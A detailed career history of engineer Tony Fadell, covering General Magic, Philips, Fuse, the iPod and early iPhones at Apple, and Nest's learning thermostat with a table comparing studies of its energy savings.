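# Tony Fadell's career, from General Magic and the iPod to Nest and Build Collective

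## Before Apple: General Magic, Philips and Fuse, 1991–2001

Tony Fadell (born 1969) is an American engineer who led the hardware of Apple's iPod and early iPhones, founded the thermostat maker Nest Labs and now invests in startups. In the decade before those products, almost nothing he worked on sold well. Biographical sketches, including the Academy of Achievement's *Tony Fadell* and the Computer History Museum's *Creating Disruption* (2022), often credit him with more than 300 patents. A patent can list several inventors, so this is not a count of what he invented alone.

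Fadell studied computer engineering at the University of Michigan, where he also ran Constructive Instruments, a small company that made multimedia software for children. He graduated in 1991 and moved to California. Much of the story of the next ten years comes from Fadell's interviews and his 2022 book *Build*, but trade magazines covered some of the products at release, and several former colleagues have given their own accounts.

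### General Magic

General Magic, the company Fadell wanted to join, had started as a project inside Apple. Marc Porat, who came to Apple's Advanced Technology Group in 1988, duct-taped an electronic organiser to a Motorola mobile phone and argued that the two should become one small, beautiful object. Andy Hertzfeld and Bill Atkinson, who had written much of the original Macintosh software, joined him. In May 1990 the three spun the project out of Apple as a separate company. Apple kept a 10 percent stake, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*, and Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, joined General Magic's board.

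In Brandknew's *What Happened to General Magic?*, a reprint of an oral history from New York magazine, Hertzfeld says the project left Apple because one company can make a computer by itself, but a communicator needs standards that other companies' devices and networks also follow. So General Magic recruited those companies, starting with Sony, Motorola and AT&T. Philips, Matsushita (now Panasonic), Toshiba and others followed, until the "Alliance" had 16 members. Each founding partner put in up to $6 million. General Magic would supply the software and much of the chip design, and the partners would build the devices and run the networks. According to *The iPhone That Never Was*, their combined share of the world's communications industry was so large that a lawyer opened each Alliance meeting by listing the subjects that antitrust law barred them from discussing.

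The first products were personal digital assistants (PDAs), handheld computers of the 1990s that managed contacts, calendars, notes and messages and were forerunners of the smartphone. Two pieces of software set General Magic's PDAs apart, and *Just Like Magic?* (Halfhill and Reinhardt, 1994) described both for readers of the computer magazine Byte. One was Magic Cap, the operating system, which showed a drawing of a desk on the screen. The owner tapped the telephone on the desk to make a call, or the calendar to add an appointment. A hallway led from the desk to other rooms, and the street outside had shops and services. Owners did not need to know what a directory was or how a program differed from a document.

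Telescript, the other piece, was a programming language for messages. A Telescript message could be a small program, which the company called an agent. If the owner wanted an airline fare, the handheld would dial into the network and upload an agent for a server to run. If the answer was on another server, the agent could pause, move there with its data, and resume where it had stopped. This suited a weak device on a slow telephone line, because the servers did the heavy computing. It also made the device much less useful without a network that ran Telescript, and the company's partner AT&T was building one.

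Fadell had read about General Magic in the rumour pages of MacWEEK and Macworld. By his own account, he arrived at the office at 8:30 one morning in a jacket and tie, carrying his résumé, and found a few engineers who had been up all night and wanted him to leave. Michael Stern, the company's lawyer, remembers him pestering people until they gave in. He started in 1992 as a diagnostics engineer, a job that involves testing a device's circuits and its firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. He stayed about three years and rose to systems architect, working on how to divide tasks between the chips and the software.

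In the oral history, Fadell and his colleague Steve Jarrett both describe a trip to Japan to show General Magic's next generation of hardware to Mitsubishi Electric, an Alliance member. The Mitsubishi engineers asked where the modem was on Fadell's diagram. A modem turns data into sounds that a telephone line can carry. At the time it was a separate chip, but in General Magic's design the main processor did the job in software. More engineers came in to hear the explanation again. One of them put his head on the table, and the host told the visitors, "You have just obsoleted Kato-san's division."

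It is harder to say how much of this was Fadell's own work. He presented the architecture, but Amy Lindburg, a hardware engineer at the company, says another colleague, Zarko Draganic, later spun out the software modem. The Academy of Achievement lists the Sony Magic Link and the Motorola Envoy among devices that Fadell developed, which is generous. He started as a junior engineer, by his own account "the lowest guy on the totem pole", and rose quickly in a large and gifted team. Andy Rubin, later a founder of Android, led the development of the Envoy.

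Sony launched the Magic Link on 28 September 1994, two years late according to Coates and Rachleff's Stanford business school case, *General Magic* (2007). Pen-Based Computing's *Sony's Magical Tour de Force* (1994) gave a list price of $955 and a typical shop price of $899. Byte's *Sony releases Magic Cap device* (1994) gave a price of $995, plus $9.95 a month for PersonaLink, AT&T's Telescript network. The device was a 1.2-pound tablet with a stylus, a grey screen without a backlight, one megabyte of working memory and a socket for a telephone cable. It could not connect on the move without an optional pager card. Motorola's Envoy, which went on sale in early 1995, had a radio modem, but it cost $1,500, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the data fees could reach $400 a month or more.

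Andy Reinhardt, who reviewed the Magic Link for Byte within weeks of its launch, thought it was the most usable pen-based PDA so far. He liked the interface and did not miss a keyboard. But he found the device sluggish and its modem too slow, and out of the box it could reach only PersonaLink and America Online. He also saw a problem with the whole idea, because Sony had designed the device for consumers but priced it for business people, who would find that it did not run their usual software.

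Sales were poor by every account, but the figures differ. Hertzfeld recalls hoping to sell 100,000 of the first Sony devices and selling about 15,000, or 15 percent of the target. *The iPhone That Never Was* puts the total at 3,000 in six months, many of them to friends and family. AppleInsider's *'General Magic' tells story of Apple vets who created a smartphone* gives a figure of fewer than 3,000 but doesn't specify a period. Hertzfeld's number may cover a longer period, which would reconcile the figures.

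General Magic went public anyway in February 1995, before investors had absorbed the sales figures. Its shares, priced at $14, opened at $32 but lost 85 percent of their value within a year. The offering brought in $96 million, and the company raised about $200 million in all. Fadell has since cited "over a billion dollars invested", which is roughly five times too high unless he includes what the partners spent on their own devices and networks.

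Most of the people who were there say the product came too early. Lindburg points out that the company's imagined customer, whom it called Joe Sixpack, did not yet have e-mail. That explains a good deal, but management was also at fault. *The iPhone That Never Was* draws on footage that the company's own videographers shot in the 1990s, and blames too much money and too much freedom. Engineers built nearly everything from scratch and turned away a colleague who tried to organise their schedule, saying they did not need managers. Hertzfeld admits that he was animating a flipping coin for the game room as a deadline approached. The finished device came with a 200-page manual. In the 2018 documentary made from that footage, Fadell says he came to see that nobody had settled what they were building, for whom, at what price or by when.

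Hertzfeld also blames Sculley, who sat on General Magic's board while Apple reworked its own PDA, the Newton, into a cheap pocket device and launched it a year ahead of Sony. It felt like a betrayal, but the Newton flopped too, so it can hardly have taken General Magic's market. The web did more damage, because PersonaLink was a closed network and, by the time it launched, the public was starting to discover a free and open one. The delay mattered here, since a launch on schedule in 1992 would have come before web browsers reached the public. AT&T shut PersonaLink in 1996, and the partners had stopped making Magic Cap devices by 1997. General Magic turned to voice services and closed in 2002.

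### Philips

Fadell had left long before then. In *Is Tony Fadell the next Steve Jobs or … the next Larry Page?*, a Fortune profile, Lashinsky (2014) writes that Fadell had failed to persuade his bosses at General Magic to make their own device for Magic Cap. Philips, the Dutch electronics company and an Alliance partner, was more receptive. Fadell moved there in 1995, helped found its Mobile Computing Group and became the group's chief technology officer and director of engineering.

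Fadell, then in his twenties, was CTO of only the mobile computing group at Philips, according to a speaker biography from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, and TechRadar's *Great tech innovators*. Some later profiles have inflated the title, including one in the gadget magazine Stuff that introduced him as "CTO of Philips".

The group built its handhelds on Windows CE, a small version of Windows that Microsoft had written for such devices. Philips put its own effort into the hardware, which was nearly the opposite of General Magic's approach. The first product, the Velo 1, appeared at the Comdex trade show in late 1996 and went on sale in the United States in 1997 for $599.99. It had a small keyboard, a backlit touchscreen in four shades of grey and four megabytes of memory, and it ran on two AA batteries.

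The Velo also had a software modem. Most rival handhelds needed a plug-in modem card, which drained the batteries quickly. The Velo's Philips processor could handle audio signals itself, so it did most of the modem's work. The modem ran at 19.2 kilobits per second, eight times as fast as the Magic Link's. The idea had earlier upset the engineers at Mitsubishi. The Velo cost a third less than Sony's Magic Link.

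Byte named the Velo 1 the best handheld at Comdex, PC Magazine made it an Editors' Choice, and it won a bronze in Business Week's design awards for 1997. Philips followed it in 1998 with the faster Velo 500 and the Nino, a palm-sized device with a stylus and some voice control but no keyboard. The company dropped the Velo in 2000 and the Nino in 2001.

Lashinsky writes that the two Philips pocket computers "had some success", but says elsewhere in the same article that they never amounted to much, and he gives no sales figures for either. Fadell is harsher, calling the episode a marketing failure and blaming the sales incentives: "The Philips salespeople were commissioned on selling televisions." They therefore had little reason to spend half an hour explaining a pocket computer. Fadell was an engineer blaming another department, but the good reviews are at least consistent with his account.

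He next became a vice president in Philips's strategy and ventures arm, where he worked out a plan for digital audio, covering which chips and software to back, which startups to invest in, and how the company might make money. He seems to have found the place frustrating. He told Stuff that Philips had a "green lighting process for entrepreneurial ideas", a phrase he considered a contradiction in terms. Slashdot's *iPod Engineer Tony Fadell On the Unique Nature of Apple's Design Process* relays his later claim that Philips cancelled most of its projects, while Apple shipped 99 percent of those that got past certain milestones. These are an insider's impressions, and by then he had good reason to prefer Apple.

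### RealNetworks and Fuse

Fadell played records at parties and was tired of hauling cases of CDs around. He told the Academy of Achievement that at some point his team began putting headphone jacks on handhelds so that people could listen to audiobooks, and that he then realized the same device could hold music if it had enough memory. The MP3 format, which shrinks a song to a fraction of its size on a CD, made that practical.

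He first took the idea to RealNetworks, a Seattle company that made some of the earliest software for playing audio over the internet. He left after six weeks, following an argument over whether he would have to move to Seattle.

In July 1999 Fadell founded Fuse, which he meant to be the "Dell of consumer electronics". Dell had grown large by assembling computers from standard parts and selling them directly to customers. Selling directly would have appealed to Fadell, who had just watched television salesmen ignore his products. One of the devices he had in mind was a small hard-disk music player, with an online store to sell music for it.

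Fuse may have been building something less portable than that. In his interview with the Academy, Fadell describes the startup's product as a rack-mounted CD player, a home jukebox that copied songs from discs onto an internal hard drive as MP3 files. He describes a pocket-sized version as part of the same line of thinking, but he does not claim that Fuse had made one.

Fuse ran short of money before either product could reach the shops, and Fadell failed to raise a second round of funding. Stewart Alsop, a journalist turned venture capitalist, was one of the investors he approached. Alsop remembers the pitch as "I'm the guy who knows more about mobile products than anyone else", and he turned Fadell down. To an investor, the claim rested on a communicator that had sold perhaps 15,000 units and two PDAs that their maker could not sell.

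Fadell began looking for a larger company that might want the player, and in early 2001 Apple hired him as a contractor to design what became the iPod. Fuse still existed, and he recalls telling Apple that he could not abandon his team, then reasoning that the startup was going badly and that he could bring some of them along. Apple's own engineers were busy with the Macintosh, so he built the core of the iPod group from Fuse staff and veterans of General Magic and Philips.

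He also brought ten years' experience fitting processors, screens and batteries into small cases and dealing with the companies that made the parts. He still had to spend much of his first weeks at Apple studying the chips then available for music players.

Who deserves credit for the product idea is less clear. In one common version, Fadell pitched a hard-disk player and an online store to one company after another until Apple agreed. In Lashinsky's account, Steve Jobs and his hardware chief, Jon Rubinstein, already wanted a music player and looked for someone to build it. The two versions are compatible, since several companies were selling MP3 players by 2001 and the idea of a better one was not unusual. Fadell had worked on the problem longer than most, and he was about to run out of money.

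## The iPod and the first iPhones at Apple, 2001–2008

Apple already wanted a music player when it called Fadell. Jon Rubinstein, its hardware chief, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jon Rubinstein* (2020) that in 2000 Apple executives were studying the gadgets people plugged into their Macs, from camcorders to pocket organisers, to see which ones Apple could improve. Music players stood out because they were so bad. Small players from Nike and Philips held few songs. Hard-disk players from Creative Labs and others held plenty, but were too bulky to carry on a run and could take ten hours to fill over slow USB connections. Few people bought either kind. Pixel Envy's *The iPod Turns Twenty* quotes a CNET report that put total sales in 2000 at 500,000 across more than a dozen competing players.

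### Ten months in 2001

Rubinstein's best managers were busy with the Mac, so he looked outside Apple. He asked a former colleague from NeXT, the computer company Steve Jobs had run during his years away. The colleague was not free but suggested Fadell, whom Rubinstein reached on a ski slope.

Accounts differ by a few weeks on when this happened. In 2020 Fadell told Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, that the call came in the first week of January 2001, the first meeting was in the third, and he started work as a consultant in the fourth, according to AppleInsider's summary. Computerwoche's *The birth of the iPod* dates the first talks to February. In that version, Fadell expected Apple to ask for a PDA, and Rubinstein told him what the project really was just after he had signed a six-week contract. Steven Levy, who wrote a history of the iPod, says the contract was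 for eight weeks. Either way, it ended in the second half of March, when Fadell had to show Jobs what he had found.

Fadell had to work out how Apple could build a music player, from which components and at what cost. Apple paired him with Stan Ng, an experienced product marketer. Fadell made three styrofoam models and put his grandfather's fishing weights inside them so they felt like real devices. According to Tom's Guide's *iPod 20th anniversary tale reveals the true genius of Steve Jobs*, Ng advised him to show Jobs his favourite last. Jobs picked it up, said Apple would build it, and told Fadell he was joining the company to do so.

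Fadell reluctantly joined the staff in April. He remembers trying to slow Jobs down. Rubinstein says he had to pressure Fadell to join, and suspects from later interviews that Fadell was thinking of building the player on his own. That is plausible because CNET reported that Fadell had seen the Apple contract as a way to keep his own project at Fuse alive.

Fadell says in MacRumors' *Tony Fadell Reflects on Creating the iPod Ahead of Device's 20th Anniversary* (2021) that full development "really got started" in May and continued seven days a week. Jobs unveiled the iPod on 23 October at a small press event at Apple's headquarters, when Fadell says it was still not quite finished. It had a 5-gigabyte disk that held 1,000 songs, cost $399 and worked only with a Mac. Apple released it on 10 November.

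Fadell says he pushed to ship the iPod in under ten months, and he did, counting from late January. It took less than eight months from Jobs's approval. Rubinstein remembers it taking 11 months, but that cannot be right if the work got going in February or March, as he also says.

### Where the parts came from

Apple could move that fast because it bought much of the first iPod from other companies. The most important part was the hard drive. Rubinstein had first asked IBM for a five-gigabyte version of its tiny Microdrive, but IBM's people laughed at the price he proposed. Later, he and his colleague Jeff Williams were in Japan to review Toshiba's plans for components that Apple used in other products. At the end of the meeting, Toshiba's engineers showed them a 1.8-inch drive that they weren't sure how to use, since it held too little for a PC. Rubinstein saw at once that it would suit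 a music player. Jobs was in Tokyo, so Rubinstein asked him for $10 million to develop the player, and Williams began negotiating for exclusive supply of the drive.

Mobile phones had created a market for small screens and lithium-ion batteries, and Rubinstein's group found both in Japan. Stacked together, the drive, battery, screen and a circuit board would make a player about the size of a pack of cards. Nearly every Mac already had FireWire, Apple's fast connector, which removed the ten-hour wait to load music.

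Rubinstein says five or six companies had, or would soon have, a chip that could run a music player. Apple chose PortalPlayer's, which came with a basic operating system that Apple could modify, so the team did not have to write one. The choice of PortalPlayer was a gamble. Fadell, in posts collected in Tsai's *iPod and Other History via Tony Fadell* (2020), describes the company, without naming it, as a "tiny unknown startup who had failed once to deliver".

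A second firm, Pixo, had grown out of Apple and made software for mobile phones. Apple licensed and later bought Pixo's middleware, the layer between the operating system and the menus the owner sees. Apple's applications group, under Sina Tamaddon, designed the menus with some help from Pixo. Michael Dhuey, an Apple engineer, designed the power supply.

The core team had only 20 to 25 people at first. Fadell's recruits from his earlier companies could call on Apple's specialists in disk drives, displays and power. This was nearly the opposite of how General Magic worked. Fadell makes this comparison in the posts, writing that "long timelines are the death of daring projects".

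### The father of the iPod

Journalists have called Fadell the "father of the iPod" since at least 2008, and Rubinstein objects. In his oral history, Rubinstein says that Fadell "has re-spun the whole story" into one where Fadell came up with the idea and Jobs telephoned him, which Rubinstein calls "nonsense".

The best-known support for Fadell comes from Ben Knauss, a former manager at PortalPlayer, who told Wired in 2004 that "Tony had the business idea." MacRumors' *Tony Fadell ("Father of iPod") Leaves Apple* (2008) repeated the quotation when Fadell stepped down. Knauss was well placed to know what Fadell had been pitching, but less so to know what Apple's executives had discussed before they hired Fadell.

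Fadell did have plans at Fuse, but Apple had decided separately that it wanted a player. He supports this in Computerwoche, where he says Apple thought it could make a better player and "they asked for me to do some designs".

It is harder to settle how much existed when Fadell arrived. In the timeline he gave Collison, he says "there was no team, prototype, designs, nothing". Rubinstein says he already had the drive, the screen, the battery and a small group investigating the idea. Both could be roughly right, since Apple could have had a list of parts but no design. But Rubinstein gives no date for the Toshiba meeting, so it is not certain that it came before Fadell's first day.

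The two men also disagree about the deal with Toshiba. Fadell says "I/we negotiated" an agreement that kept the drive from competitors for more than three years, while Rubinstein says Williams negotiated it. The journalist Tripp Mickle also credits Rubinstein with finding the drive and pressing Apple to buy up the supply, according to iMore's summary of his book.

Credit for other parts of the iPod is clearer. Phil Schiller, Apple's head of product marketing, thought of the scroll wheel. Rival players had plus and minus buttons that moved through a list one song at a time, which was too slow for a thousand songs. Schiller had seen a wheel on an old Bang & Olufsen telephone, and Apple made the list move faster the longer the user kept turning. Apple patented the idea and, Rubinstein says, later licensed it back to Bang & Olufsen. Schiller has confirmed on Twitter that the wheel was his idea.

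Jony Ive's design team made dozens of prototypes before settling on a white plastic front set into a polished steel case, with no screws, battery door or on/off switch. Vinnie Chieco, a freelance copywriter, proposed the name iPod. Rubinstein thinks the slogan "1,000 songs in your pocket" probably came from Apple's advertising agency, although he says Jobs would have claimed credit for it.

Cult of Mac's *Who Is the Godfather of the iPod?* argues that Rubinstein probably deserves the title. He has a good case on the project's origin, but he isn't a neutral witness. He later ran Palm, an Apple competitor, and fell out with Jobs over it. He was also recalling events from 18 years earlier, and in the oral history he changes his mind about dates as he speaks.

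Fadell has sometimes been more modest than the title suggests. In 2020 he called the iPod a "team effort" and claimed only to have been "at the starting point" of its first 18 generations. "Chief engineer of the iPod" would be a fairer title, because he led the engineering and turned an idea and some promising parts into a product on a schedule that Apple had not managed before.

### Growth, 2002–2008

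The first iPod sold respectably, but its market was small because it required a Mac. Rob Walker's 2003 article *The Guts of a New Machine*, republished by Design Observer, put total iPod sales at about 1.4 million. According to Apple, the iPod led the market that summer, with 31 percent of music players sold and 56 percent of the money spent on them.

Sales then took off, helped by Apple's online music store, cheaper models and a version for Windows. Jobs had resisted Windows because he wanted the iPod to sell Macs. Rubinstein says he and Schiller badgered Jobs until he swore at them and told them to do whatever they wanted. Fadell remembers Jobs letting Walt Mossberg, the Wall Street Journal's technology columnist, settle the argument, and Jobs may well have done both. Mossberg recalls the conversation but says he wasn't trying to convince anyone.

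Jobs also tried to cancel the iPod mini, a smaller, cheaper model released in 2004. Rubinstein arrived as Jobs was leaving the room and told the team to keep going. In Rubinstein's view, the mini made the iPod take off.

The 2005 iPod nano stored music on flash memory chips instead of a disk. Fadell recalls that Jobs called him to the boardroom to sign a $4 billion order for chips from Samsung and asked him whether they were ordering the right thing. He says it was the largest order Apple had ever placed, and that the nano was about to use more than 40 percent of the world's flash memory.

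By then he was running much of the engineering. Apple made him vice president of iPod engineering in 2004. On 14 October 2005, Apple (2005) announced that Rubinstein would retire on 31 March 2006 and that Fadell would succeed him as senior vice president of the iPod division.

Apple's reported sales total roughly 170 million iPods through September 2008, just before Fadell left that job. The usual estimate is that Apple had sold 450 million by May 2022, when it discontinued the last model. By that estimate, more than half of all iPods were sold after he left the job. Many of those were the iPod touch, which was more like an iPhone without the phone than like earlier iPods.

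### The rival iPhone prototypes

In 2005 a phone that played music was an obvious threat to the iPod. 9to5Mac reports that Fadell and Scott Forstall, who led the iPhone's software, both cite this threat as one reason for making a phone. Apple first put its music software on a Motorola phone, the ROKR, which Rubinstein calls "a terrible product".

Apple's first attempt at its own phone was an iPod with a phone inside. It kept the click wheel, the iPod's main control, which worked well for choosing a name from a list. To call any other number, the user had to turn the wheel like the dial of a rotary phone, and there was no practical way to type a message. Fadell says the dialling was "the ultimate death of it" in an interview quoted by iDownloadBlog's *Apple's "iPod Phone" prototypes had a click wheel*.

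Other engineers at Apple were working on a multi-touch screen, which can follow several fingers at once. Apple had bought FingerWorks, which had multi-touch patents, while it was considering tablets. Rubinstein says the processors of the time could not drive a tablet-sized display, but a phone's screen was small enough.

iMore's *How Tony Fadell lost a prototype iPhone, made a secret stylus* describes two branches of one secret project, code-named Purple. Fadell's team had the more conservative branch, P1, which grew from the iPod, and Forstall's team had P2, with the touch screen. Brian Merchant tells the story in much the same way in his 2017 book *The One Device*. MacStories' *A Frontline Perspective on the Birth of the iPhone* summarises his account as a series of battles, the first of them over whether to adapt the iPod's hardware or build a multi-touch device.

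In a January 2017 interview with The Verge, which MacSurfer carried, Fadell denied that two teams had competed, one to turn the iPod into a phone and the other to shrink the Mac's operating system. He told Wired that there were more than two projects. Besides the phone with a wheel, there was a video iPod with a large touch screen, which AppleInsider's *Tony Fadell explains early iPhone development process* describes in more detail. Apple wanted room for widescreen video without making the device bigger, so it removed the physical wheel and drew one on the screen. By this account, the iPod group was one of the sources of the touch-screen phone as well as the group behind the rejected wheel design. Fadell has an obvious interest in this version, but photographs of the prototypes do show a virtual wheel.

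Rubinstein admits that his side lost the argument over software. He and Steve Sakoman, an engineer in the iPod group, wanted to build the phone on Linux, the free operating system, with parts of Mac OS X on top. Chip makers already wrote Linux drivers, the programs that let an operating system control a chip, so Apple would have had less to write. Forstall and Avie Tevanian, Apple's software chief, wanted to build the phone entirely on Mac OS X. Forstall promised Jobs that his team could do it, Jobs backed him, and Sakoman quit.

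Apple chose the touch screen and Forstall's software for the iPhone, and Fadell's group built the hardware. Forstall has said much less in public about their rivalry than Fadell has. After Apple pushed Forstall out in 2012, Fadell told the BBC that Forstall had got what he deserved.

### Fadell's part in the iPhone

From March 2006 Fadell was responsible for the iPhone's hardware, firmware and accessories. Rubinstein says Fadell was already running the project before then, and that he, Rubinstein, helped choose the suppliers and build the team. They picked Infineon, a German chip maker, to supply the part that connected the phone to the mobile network.

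Fadell said in a conversation at the Computer History Museum that it took about five months to become confident in multi-touch (Markoff, 2017, *Computing for the Whole World*). The first version was the size of a ping-pong table. His team shrank it until it fitted in a hand, and reviewed a list of risks every week before giving up the alternatives.

The phone was far from ready when Jobs presented it in January 2007. Fred Vogelstein's book on the iPhone describes rehearsals in which it dropped calls, lost its internet connection, froze or shut itself down. Andy Grignon, an engineer who worked on the phone's radios, had rarely seen Jobs get through the 90-minute presentation without a glitch. The model Jobs showed also had a plastic screen, which Apple then realised would scratch. Fadell's team replaced it with glass in the three months before the phone went on sale in June.

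Biographies credit Fadell with the first three generations of the iPhone. He oversaw the original and the iPhone 3G through their releases, the latter in July 2008. The third, the 3GS, came out in June 2009, seven months after he stepped down, though much of its early design presumably dates from his time in the job. Apple had sold about 13 million iPhones by the end of September 2008, a small fraction of later sales.

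Fadell also influenced the iPad, which Apple released after he left. Jobs first planned to use a low-power Intel chip in it. Fadell argued for a chip based on the ARM design, as in the iPhone, because it was simpler and used less power. Isaacson (2011) writes in *Steve Jobs* that Fadell shouted "Wrong, wrong, wrong!" at one meeting and put his Apple badge on the table, threatening to resign. Other engineers supported him, and Jobs gave way.

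Another anecdote shows why Fadell's stories need checking. According to Fortune (2017), Merchant's book described Schiller fighting for a physical keyboard on the first iPhone until Jobs told him to go along with the plan or leave. Fadell was among the former employees quoted on the record. Schiller denied the claim, and Fadell then agreed that it was untrue, according to an update to 9to5Mac's *'One Device' book excerpt teases details of iPhone origin story* (2017).

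### Leaving Apple

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2008 that Fadell was leaving for personal reasons. Apple (2008) said on 4 November that he was reducing his role to spend more time with his family and would stay as an adviser to Jobs. Mark Papermaster, a vice president at IBM, would take over iPod and iPhone hardware. Fortune (2010) later recalled that outsiders had at one point thought Fadell might be second in line to succeed Jobs, after Tim Cook. Fadell was still little known to the public. Elmer-DeWitt (2008), in *Losing Tony Fadell*, added "Tony who?" after reporting the loss of one of Apple's stars.

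*Transition Agreement* (Cooperman, 2008) sets out the terms. Apple's general counsel signed it on 3 November, and Apple later disclosed it as an exhibit to a securities filing. Fadell immediately resigned as senior vice president and became a part-time special adviser on $300,000 a year until at least 24 March 2010. He gave up 155,000 unvested stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date, and Apple agreed to recommend a new grant of 77,500. The new units would vest on 24 March 2010 if he was still employed, or earlier if Apple dismissed him without cause.

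In return, he could not work for anyone else without Apple's written consent. He also agreed not to speak publicly about Apple without permission until a year after he left, and not to recruit its employees during that year.

In the same agreement, Apple promised to let Fadell read its announcements in advance and said they would not suggest he had been demoted or dismissed. The public statement is therefore weak evidence of why he left. The clause doesn't show that Apple pushed him out, though, because such clauses are common when executives leave. He remained an adviser until March 2010, with no visible role in the company.

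## Nest Labs: the learning thermostat, the sale to Google and the exit, 2010–2016

Fadell wrote the business plan for Nest Labs in 2009 in Paris, while he was still an adviser to Apple. In May 2010 he and Matt Rogers, who had worked with him on the iPod and iPhone, founded the company in Palo Alto, California.

Fadell got the idea for the thermostat while building a holiday house at Lake Tahoe. He wanted the house to use little energy, and he disliked every thermostat he could buy for it. The Academy of Achievement quotes him calling it "unacceptable" that a device controlling 10 percent of US energy had fallen so far behind. Published figures support his estimate. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports that homes use 22 percent of the country's energy. *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (Nest Labs, 2014) cites a government figure that heating and cooling take about 54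 percent of home energy use, which makes roughly 12 percent of the national total.

Programmable thermostats already existed, but many owners did not program them. These thermostats save energy through setbacks, periods when the house can be cooler in winter or warmer in summer because people are asleep or out. Nest Labs' *Energy Savings from the Nest Learning Thermostat* (2015) cites a research review which reported that 42 percent of US households had a programmable thermostat in 2008 and that only 47 percent of those, or about a fifth of all households, were running a program. The Environmental Protection Agency stopped giving programmable thermostats its Energy Star label in 2009.

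Fadell and Rogers built a learning thermostat, which sets its own heating and cooling schedule based on the household's habits. Nest announced it on 25 October 2011 at $249, when an ordinary programmable model cost $30 to $40.

### How the thermostat learns

Owners turn a metal ring on the Nest thermostat to choose a temperature, much as iPod owners turned the wheel to choose a song. Sensors measure the room's temperature and humidity and detect people moving nearby. The thermostat gets local weather over the internet and records when the heating or cooling runs. Its software uses machine learning, which Fadell later cited as evidence of his experience with AI.

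In trials before the launch of its learning thermostat, Nest gave people a ready-made schedule, but they over-adjusted it and wasted more energy than if they had started with nothing. They also disliked it when the thermostat chose a temperature they had never set. So Nest decided that the schedule would start empty, change quickly at first, and contain only temperatures the owner had picked.

If the thermostat's motion sensor detects nobody for about two hours, a feature called Auto-Away overrides the schedule and switches to an energy-saving temperature that the owner has chosen. The schedule resumes when somebody comes back.

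The thermostat must also work out how fast the house warms up. Heat escapes at a rate of roughly U × A × ΔT, where A is the surface area of the house, ΔT is the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and U measures how easily heat passes through the walls, roof and windows. Nest used this formula in its simulations, but an installed thermostat has no information about U or A. Nest's *Thermal Model and HVAC Control White Paper* explains that the software instead compares the indoor temperature with the weather and the running of the heating, hour after hour, until it can predict the indoor temperature from the other two. It can then start the heating early enough to reach a temperature on time. Nest replaced the prediction model in autumn 2015, and the number of heated homes with forecasts accurate to within 1.8°F an hour ahead rose by more than 60 percent.

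Suppose a couple who both go out to work install the thermostat early on a Monday in January. They turn it to 70°F at 7 am, down to 62°F when they leave at 8, up to 70°F at 6 pm and down to 62°F at 10 pm. On this first day, the thermostat holds each temperature until they next turn the ring, and stores all four choices.

On Tuesday the thermostat begins to repeat the couple's adjustments. If the heating warms this house by 4°F an hour, it has to start at 5 am to get from 62°F to 70°F by 7. The couple find 70°F too warm at breakfast and turn it down to 68°F, which changes the setting for the mornings that follow. On Saturday and Sunday they are at home and turn the heating back up after the usual drop at 8 am, which gives the weekend its own schedule. On Sunday afternoon they go out for four hours, and Auto-Away lowers the temperature about two hours after they leave.

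After about a week the schedule settles, and a single change no longer alters it. According to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, the thermostat then needs at least two similar changes. If a user chooses a new temperature on a Monday and a Tuesday, it applies to every weekday. Making the change on two Mondays in a row affects only Mondays, while making it on a Friday and a Saturday affects all seven days. These rules are from later software, and the original version was worse at distinguishing habits from one-off changes.

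Yang and Newman interviewed 23 early users in 19 households in 2012. Most liked the thermostat, especially its looks and the phone app, but were less happy with the learning. One man turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, and the thermostat began doing it every day. He had been pleased with the thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. Nearly all the main users were men, and most were comfortable with technology, so other buyers may well have found the thermostat harder to use.

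Nest redesigned how its thermostat learned in November 2014. In a six-week trial, people with the new version adjusted the temperature 8 percent less often and edited their schedules 31 percent less often than people with the old one. When asked which version they preferred, 46 percent of people with the new version chose it, as did 36 percent of a control group who had been told they were getting it but still had the old one.

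### How much energy it saves

Nest first estimated the savings by simulation, in *Nest Learning Thermostat Efficiency Simulation* (2012), which put them at $173 a year for the average home and at 19.5 percent for thermostats with a good schedule. Nest compared this with a house kept at one temperature all the time, and assumed that about 92 percent of households lived that way. But when it surveyed its ordinary customers, 65 percent said they had owned a programmable thermostat, and 71 percent of those had been running a program, so nearly half had already been making some of the savings.

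For the 2015 paper, Nest instead used utility bills from customers who had also joined MyEnergy, an energy-tracking service that Nest owned. The company compared their bills before and after installation with those of MyEnergy users who had no Nest thermostat. It valued the savings at $131 to $145 a year for a home with gas heating and central air conditioning, enough to cover the thermostat's original price in under two years.

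Several outside groups also measured savings. Nest's paper summarises pilots by the Indiana utility Vectren and the nonprofit Energy Trust of Oregon, and BPA, a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, ran its own. In Britain, Nest commissioned a study from the Behavioural Insights Team, reported in *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017). Brandon, Clapp and colleagues tested a Honeywell smart thermostat in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), so their results are only indirect evidence about Nest.

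| Study | Homes | Design | Heating energy saved | Cooling energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest Labs, US | 735 for gas, 624 for electricity | Bills before and after, with a comparison group | 9.6% | 17.5% of heating and cooling electricity |
| Vectren, Indiana | 300 with Nest, 300 with an ordinary programmable model | Utility pilot | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Energy Trust of Oregon | 185 with heat pumps | Pilot | 12% | Not reported |
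| BPA, Washington | 176 thermostats, in homes with heat pumps | Field pilot | 12% | Not reported |
| Park, UK | 276 | Small randomised trial | 6–7% | Not measured |
| Brandon and colleagues, California | 1,385, Honeywell thermostats | Two randomised trials | No significant change in total gas use | No significant change in total electricity use |

The Indiana pilot also tested ordinary programmable thermostats, which a contractor installed and set up. They saved 5.0 percent of heating energy, less than half as much as the Nest, but 13.1 percent of cooling energy, almost as much as the Nest. Much of the benefit for air conditioning may therefore come from having any working schedule.

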